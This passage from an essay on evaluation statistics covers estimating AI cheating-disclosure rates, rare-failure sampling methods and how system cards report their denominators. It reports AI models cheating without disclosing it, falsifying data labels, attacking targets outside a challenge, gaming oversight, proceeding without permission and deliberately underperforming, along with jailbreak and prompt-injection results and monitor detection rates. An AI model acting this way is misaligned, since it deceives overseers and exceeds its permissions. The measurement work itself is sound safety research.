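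One cheating run on an ordinary task therefore counts as much as 81 on loophole tasks. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, measures the loss of precision. With 32 cheating runs on loophole tasks and one on an ordinary task, it is only about 2. If the evaluator split the test equally between the two task types, a test that found any cheating on ordinary tasks would typically find one such run and 18 on loophole tasks, giving an effective sample size of about 7.

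Most such tests would find no cheating on ordinary tasks, so the observed disclosure rate would apply only to loophole tasks. If the evaluator knows from other data that loophole tasks account for 90% of cheating, and the model discloses half of its cheating on them, the overall disclosure rate must be between 45% and 55%. An evaluator who uses a pilot test to find tempting tasks should measure the rates on them in separate runs, for the same reason as in sample splitting.

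*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) automates the search for inputs that cause failures. Its method repeatedly samples inputs, finds which ones cause failures and shifts the next round of sampling towards similar inputs. It also mixes in samples from the original distribution to bound the weights. If these make up a tenth of the samples, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

### Several runs of the same prompt

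More runs of the same few prompts may add little information. If the older model's 60 cheating runs came from six tasks, with ten runs each, and half of the variance in disclosure lay between tasks, correcting for clustering would divide the 60 runs by 5.5, giving an effective sample of about 11. The interval for the model's disclosure rate would widen from 38%–62% to about 24%–76%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) includes the number of sources in planning an evaluation's precision.

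The hierarchical bootstrap accounts for clusters by resampling in two stages. It draws tasks with replacement, draws runs with replacement within each chosen task, and recalculates the ratio. Evaluators should apply it to all tasks, not just those with cheating, so that the denominator varies too.

This method is unreliable when there are very few cheating runs. If all four of the newer model's cheating runs came from two tasks out of a large number, about 14% of resamples would include neither task, so their disclosure rate would be undefined. If the model had disclosed its cheating in none of the four runs, every resample with a defined rate would give 0%, and the interval would have zero width. Resampling also cannot represent kinds of cheating that were not observed in the test.

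In simulations with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on cluster-adjusted standard errors still had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, a form of partial pooling, had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The researchers again generated the data from the model they fitted.

### Importance sampling

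When failures are extremely rare, evaluators can sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create this version by steering the model's activations towards harmful responses. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and unsafe models, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimated harm rate from n samples is

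(1/n) Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x).

A harmful response that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe model as under the original counts as 0.01 of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

The tests covered five models and 313 harmful requests. The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the paper reports an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. But the comparison excludes requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

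The estimate can be far off if the unsafe model fails in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose the original model produces one kind of harmful response with probability 0.001% and another with probability 0.009%, for a total of 0.01%. The unsafe model produces the first kind 10% of the time and the second only once in a million samples. A test of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain about 100 responses of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate will be about 0.001%, ten times too low, and will look precise. About one test in 1,000 will include a response of the second kind, and that single response will raise the estimate to about 9%.

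Importance sampling could also estimate a disclosure rate, as the weighted number of disclosed cheating runs divided by the weighted number of all cheating runs. Both numbers are estimates, so the result would need an interval like Fieller's. The unsafe model would also have to produce both disclosed and undisclosed cheating, and the probabilities used for the weights would have to cover the whole chain of thought. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to reasoning models but tested only non-reasoning models on single requests.

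Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model, so they need no second model. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure, based on the model's internal activations.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar idea to prompts. They express the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities, such as the chance that a response is long and the chance that a long response is very long. Three stages with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 2% would give 0.02%. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results describe an artificial distribution of prompts and should not be read as rates in deployment.

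### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of rare failures by extending a trend. They blend the next-word scores of Qwen3 4B with those of a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. A parameter α sets the blend, from 0 for the modified version to 1 for the original. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, so they extend the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the rate were 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the estimate would be 0.1%.

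The test used harmful requests from HarmBench with which the original model never complied in 100 attempts. Each request in the first group had at least one compliant response in 100,000 attempts, and those in the second group had none. AUROC measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. It is the probability that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random one from the second. Extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to reach the same AUROC.

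This result shows that the method ranks requests by risk well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. The AUROC would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The test also covers one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri say the straight-line relationship may not hold elsewhere. They also found that extrapolation beat importance sampling, but they sampled directly from the version without refusals, whereas Angell and colleagues first tuned their unsafe model to reduce the error.

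*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence that estimated rates can be accurate. It combines extrapolation with importance sampling and compares the results with direct measurements. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate. The method could estimate failure rates as low as about 0.001% for fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, using up to about 1,000 labelled responses and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute. Direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of responses.

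An error of a factor of three may be acceptable for telling whether a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses or once in a million, but it is too large to show that a new model fails half as often as an old one. The direction of the error also matters, since an underestimate can hide a real danger while an overestimate wastes auditors' time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalise one kind of error more heavily.

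### Choosing a different quantity

Sometimes the evaluator needs only the joint rate of undisclosed cheating, not the conditional rate. The joint rate is the share of all runs that contain cheating an overseer could not learn about from the model's reasoning. The next table gives intervals for both rates.

| Quantity | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rate among cheating runs | 50% (38% to 62%) | 25% (5% to 70%) |
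| Undisclosed cheating among all runs | 1.5% (1.1% to 2.1%) | 0.15% (0.05% to 0.44%) |

The same runs that leave the change in disclosure uncertain show clearly that undisclosed cheating became less common on these tasks.

The difference between two joint rates estimates how many fewer bad runs a developer can expect from switching models. Here it is 1.35 percentage points, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.0, or between 8 and 20 fewer undisclosed cheating runs per 1,000. A difference has no denominator that can approach zero, so it remains defined even if neither model cheats. It helps in deciding whether an intervention is worthwhile, but it makes a change from 0.02% to 0.01% look negligible even if each failure is catastrophic.

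Expected harm per run accounts for severity by multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it does, then adding the results. If undisclosed cheating does 10 units of harm and disclosed cheating does 1, because someone can correct it, expected harm is 0.165 units per run for the older model and 0.016 for the newer one. If each of the newer model's undisclosed cheating runs did ten times as much harm, its expected harm would be 0.15, and it would lose most of its advantage. The harm from each kind of failure is often harder to estimate than the rate.

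Expected harm also scales with use. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that answers a million queries a day and fails once in a million will produce about one harmful output a day.

The conditional rate is still the right quantity for describing what happens once a model misbehaves, which is what matters to an overseer who reads the model's reasoning or a developer choosing a monitor. It can also help predict outcomes in a deployment with a different base rate, if the model's behaviour when it cheats stays the same.

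Suppose that a deployment is so tempting that both models cheat in 3% of runs. Undisclosed cheating would then occur in 1.5% of the older model's runs and 2.25% of the newer model's, so the newer model would have the higher joint rate, although it had the lower one in the test. Even if the 3% were known exactly, the interval for the newer model would be 0.9% to 2.9%, so its four cheating runs are too few to show which model would be safer in that deployment.

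## What published evaluations report about their denominators

If an evaluator publishes the number of cheating runs, readers can tell that a disclosure rate of 25% is based on only four. How much evaluators publish about their denominators varies widely, sometimes within a single document.

### Six results from one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested the model for release, compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on dozens of measures. The six measures in the next table illustrate different ways of reporting. They are not a random sample, and one developer's card cannot show what is usual in the industry.

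| Result | Denominator | What the card gives |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour | 54,218 coding tasks | Both counts |
| Refusal of known jailbreaks | Prompts written to defeat earlier models | Rates with 95% intervals |
| Misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks | Varies by type of outcome | Rates to one decimal place |
| Falsified data labels | 10,000 runs for Astra, 100 for Sol | Both counts |
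| Behaviour shaped by awareness of oversight | Runs graded as aligned | The gate, with a warning that its pass rate changes |
| Monitorability | Positive cases or affected questions | A minimum number or share |

For the first result, OpenAI took past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had each model write the next turn of the same conversations, so both models had the same fixed denominator. A monitor raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's, which is 53% fewer for Astra. Readers can calculate a 95% interval of 30% to 69% fewer from these counts, if the tasks are independent and the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. A paired interval would be no wider, but calculating it requires the number of tasks on which the monitor flagged both models.

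These flags are not confirmed cases. If 16 of each model's flags were false alarms, real cases would have fallen 68%, from 57 to 18.

OpenAI also repeated the comparison after excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra then had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra showed such awareness on 9.6% of tasks and Sol on 2.8%, so the second comparison still covers between 87.6% and 90.4% of the tasks.

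The workplace results are harder to interpret because the table has no counts or intervals. Without extra instructions, Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%. Since an unauthorised transaction is a misaligned outcome, the two rates cannot have the same denominator.

Astra circumvented restrictions in 0.0% of cases, compared with 0.4% for Sol. With 500 cases per model, those rates would mean no events for Astra and two for Sol, and Astra's true rate could be as high as 0.6%. With 50,000 cases per model, they would mean fewer than 25 events for Astra and about 200 for Sol, which would be strong evidence of an improvement.

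Astra's overall rate was 3.4%, or 3.0% when it also had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. OpenAI describes this as a further reduction. A drop of that size would be statistically significant in separate samples only if each condition had about 15,000 cases.

The jailbreak results have intervals, but these do not account for how OpenAI chose the prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected the earlier models to do worse for this reason. This selection exaggerates the newer model's advantage, much like the winner's curse.

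The card reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. The larger sample was appropriate for Astra because, at a rate of 0.17%, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval for Astra's rate is 0.11% to 0.27%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave counts. In its simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

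Another of AISI's results has an unclear denominator. Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, and 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If both figures are shares of the same runs, and Astra went ahead this way only after asking, it did so in a third of the runs where it asked. If the 27% is instead a share of the runs where it asked, Astra went ahead in 22% of all runs.

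### When the model affects which cases count

OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI measures this among runs graded as aligned, because an aligned result means less if the model behaved well only for the grader.

The two models' runs pass this gate at very different rates. In one test at maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked a planted decoy in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did, so at most 44.6% of Sol's runs were eligible, compared with all of Astra's. If 10% of each model's eligible runs showed oversight gaming, the rate across all runs would be 10% for Astra but less than 5% for Sol. OpenAI defines the gate separately for each test and warns that the share of runs passing it also changes during training.

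Refusals create a similar problem in tests of dangerous knowledge. On a set of 60 questions about the practical skills needed to create a biological threat, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% with refusals and partial safe answers counted as correct. These percentages match 38 and 54 correct answers, so 16 questions account for the difference. Leaving those 16 out would give 38 of 44, or 86%. Astra would then exceed OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern, which it doesn't if the 16 stay in the denominator and count as wrong. OpenAI publishes both the 63.33% and 90.00% scores, which is better than excluding the 16 questions because the two scores bound what Astra could have achieved by answering everything.

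Outside evaluators used different methods to score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in its score. Vals AI published one score that included those answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of tasks, and the evaluators reported results for the "untouched" tasks separately.

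If Fable solved 60% of the untouched tasks, it would score 39% with refusals counted as failures. The blended score best describes what a user of the product gets. The score on untouched tasks describes Fable alone, but only on work its safeguards allow.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards it describes trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure is a share of all sessions, so it does not give the safeguards' precision. If they triggered in 4% of sessions but were warranted in only 0.5%, at most one trigger in eight would be correct.

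Developers also have to decide what to show when there are too few eligible cases. In OpenAI's April 2026 charts, Guan and colleagues left out points below their minimum counts and explained the gaps. The Astra card instead plots some of these points as hollow markers, which show the value with a warning. A caption explains that the card omits a monitor's true positive rate on one test of deliberate underperformance because Sol never underperformed.

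OpenAI also explains that Sol's lower TPR on another test came from only two missed cases. Such notes are more useful than a blank cell, which could mean that there were no cases, the test failed, or the developer chose not to publish the result.

OpenAI charts an individual monitorability test only if both models had reportable results at most levels of reasoning effort. This makes the comparison fairer, but the charts can omit a test for both models if one of them stops misbehaving on it.

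### Definitions, rankings and case counts

Chouldechova and colleagues report that "attack success rate" means different things across studies and even within the same study. In their view, researchers often go straight from a vague idea of safety to prompts, attacks and judges without defining what they are measuring, though some define it in part. A complete definition would state the goals, the success criterion and the attack conditions, and also how individual results are combined into one score. The examples come from well-cited jailbreak papers, so they show that the problem affects prominent work but not how common it is.

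The Astra card uses two such definitions side by side. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a threefold reduction.

The number of attempts alone may not explain this difference. If attempts were independent and each had the failure rate from OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 would succeed 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra, which is still a 14-fold gap. The tests used different attacks, and successes may also be concentrated in a few scenarios.

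The February 2026 NIST report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Evaluators can use this distinction to explain what an interval covers, but for a conditional rate they also have to state which cases were eligible and how many there were.

HiveTrace's *Methodology* explains a leaderboard of guardrails (here, classifiers that separate harmful requests from safe ones). It warns that the leaderboard gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may not be statistically significant. Without these figures, readers cannot tell which differences are small enough to ignore.

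HiveTrace states which metrics it reports for datasets with only one kind of request: recall and the miss rate if every request is harmful, and the false-positive and true-negative rates if every request is safe. It is less clear how the overall score treats a group of datasets that scores zero, because the formula takes a geometric mean over only the groups with scores above zero. If the leaderboard drops the zero-score group, a guardrail with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would get 0.9 overall, while one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 would get 0.20.

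*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) reports small denominators much more fully. In the study, four models chose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, such as one for detecting fraud. Each model made 1,500 decisions in the main version of the test. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96.3% of its decisions and skipped it in about 55, while OpenAI's o3 skipped it in about 775.

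Tafveez then took selected cases where a model had skipped the inspection and changed one detail at a time to see whether the model would now inspect. Removing the duty to fix any problem found changed the decision in 64% of cases for o3, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none of 23 for GPT-5.5. Tafveez reports that Opus had no eligible cases, rather than giving it a rate of zero. The Wilson interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 0 to 14%, so its true rate could be higher than Sonnet's observed 8%.

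The study tabulates the number of cases behind each rate and gives 95% Wilson intervals. It explains that the cases were chosen for their sensitivity, so the rates show whether a detail can change a decision, not how often it does across all scenarios.

Tafveez does not rank models whose intervals overlap. This rule prevents many unsupported rankings but can also hide a real difference. For example, rates of 20 of 50 and 30 of 50 have overlapping intervals (28% to 54% and 46% to 72%), although a standard test gives a p-value just below 0.05. An interval for the difference between two models' rates is better for comparing them.

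### A reporting template

The next table applies these practices to an invented result. A developer gives a coding agent the same 1,000 tasks before and after safety training and measures how often a monitor catches destructive actions. The gate excludes runs in which a tool crashed. Before the test, the developer decided to report the monitor's TPR only if at least 20 runs contained a destructive action, because the margin of error could exceed 20 percentage points with fewer. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

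| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs that passed the gate | 960 (96%) | 900 (90%) |
| Runs with a destructive action | 48 | 3 |
| Of these, runs the monitor caught | 36 | 3 |
| Monitor's TPR | 75% (61% to 85%) | not estimable (3 of 3) |
| Known undetected destructive runs, share of all runs | 1.2% (0.7% to 2.1%) | 0% (0% to 0.4%) |
| The same, if every excluded run was one | 5.2% | 10.0% |

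Without the minimum count, the developer could have announced that the monitor's TPR rose from 75% to 100%, even though the three cases are too few to show that it improved. If there had been no destructive actions after training, the entry would be "not estimable (0 of 0)". Keeping the counts next to the label lets other researchers combine them with results from similar tests.

The joint rate fell clearly among the recorded runs, but the gate excluded 100 runs after training and only 40 before. A destructive action can crash a tool, so the excluded runs may contain destructive actions more often than the recorded ones. If 12 of the 100 contained an undetected destructive action and none of the 40 did, the improvement would disappear. The developer should inspect the crashed runs before claiming an improvement.

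Models without an estimable TPR should stay in the table, and any average TPR should state how many models it covers.

One objection is that all these figures burden readers, most of whom only want to know whether a model has become safer. A table like this for each of a system card's dozens of measures could make the important results hard to find.

The summary can still be short if the developer chooses one main rate for each question in advance, gives it with its count, such as "12 of 1,000", and puts the remaining figures in an appendix or data file. Apollo's "17 of 10,000" is no harder to read than "0.17%". This takes some extra work, but the developer already needs most of these counts to calculate the percentages, and readers usually cannot recover them from a rounded rate.
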